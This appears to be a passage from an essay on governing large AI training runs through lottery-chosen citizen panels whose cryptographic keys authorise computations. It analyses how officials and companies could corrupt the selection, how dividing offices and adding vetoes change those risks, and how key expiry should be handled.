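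The best available reply is that each level of selection can leave less to decide. A minister who appoints keyholders directly chooses 15 people, while one who appoints the head of a selecting authority chooses only that person, who then has to work within the source list, the quotas and the algorithm. If a statute fixes all three, and a foreign lottery supplies the seed for both the jury and the keyholder draws, the person running the jury draw has almost nothing left to choose. The chain of selectors then ends with a rule and a public event instead of another official.

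Fixing the rules years before a draw also limits a legislature's influence over the outcome. As with quotas, the legislature can still favour a type of person, but it cannot easily favour particular people, and it does not know which computations will be controversial by the time of the draw.

None of this ends the regress, because someone still has to write the statute, maintain the electoral roll, and decide whether a lottery has been validly cancelled. A determined majority in the legislature can also change the law between panels. But these people would have to act earlier, more openly, and with less knowledge of whom they were helping. Delaying any rule change long enough to include an election would strengthen all three constraints.

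If the outgoing authority draws the jury that appoints its successor, whoever has captured it can also capture the next authority. Florence's office-holders similarly helped choose who could follow them. A different body should run that draw each time.

### When the separate bodies work together

Dividing the work can make things worse. Suppose that an outsider has a 10% chance of corrupting any given office, and that one office performs all the steps. The outsider then has a 10% chance of controlling the selection. Now give five steps to five offices, each of which could secretly tilt the panel by itself. The chance that at least one is corrupt is

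$$1 - 0.9^5 \approx 41\%$$

Dividing control of the draw among five offices helps only if one office can detect and stop what another does. Suppose every step requires two offices to agree, and each office has an independent 10% chance of being corrupt. Both offices would be corrupt at a given step 1% of the time, and the chance of this happening at least once in five steps is about 5%.

That figure depends heavily on the offices being independent. If the same president appoints the heads of all ten offices and has a 10% chance of wanting to cheat, ten offices are no safer than one. A shared employer or funder, or a habit of moving staff between the offices, would have a similar but usually weaker effect. An AI company that wants its computations approved might find it cheaper to offer a few people future jobs than to bribe anyone now.

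Some pairs of offices are more dangerous together than others. The office that finalises the list should have no contact with anyone who could know the random number early, and the office that rules on vacancies should have none with anyone who knows who is next in line. The registrar of keys needs a check from outside the selection altogether. One possible division is:

| Step | Who does it | Who can stop it |
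|---|---|---|
| Source list | The office that keeps the electoral roll | Auditors comparing it with the census |
| Quotas and algorithm | The legislature, before invitations go out | A constitutional court |
| Invitations and pool | A contractor following a public draw | Inspectors with access to the sealed records |
| Seed | A foreign lottery and a randomness beacon | An electoral court, before the values appear |
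| Removals and replacements | An electoral court | An appeal court |
| Key registration | A separate registrar | The keyholders, who check their own keys |

The inspectors would protect the draw best if they came from groups that want opposite results. A company that hopes to train a very large model and an organisation that campaigns against such training could each name one inspector. The two inspectors would have little reason to cover for each other, and either could refuse to certify the list. The Venetians took a similar precaution when they barred a nominee's relatives from voting.

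More vetoes also mean more ways to cause delay. With ten offices and a 10% chance of corruption in each, there is a 65% chance that at least one is corrupt and could hold up the selection. If the old panel stays in office until a new one is ready, an authority that likes the old panel gains from every delay. If the old panel's keys expire on schedule, the chips stop, which benefits anyone who wants to block the computations. Expiry with a generous timetable is probably the better legal rule, because a late panel can restart the chips but cannot undo a computation that has already run.
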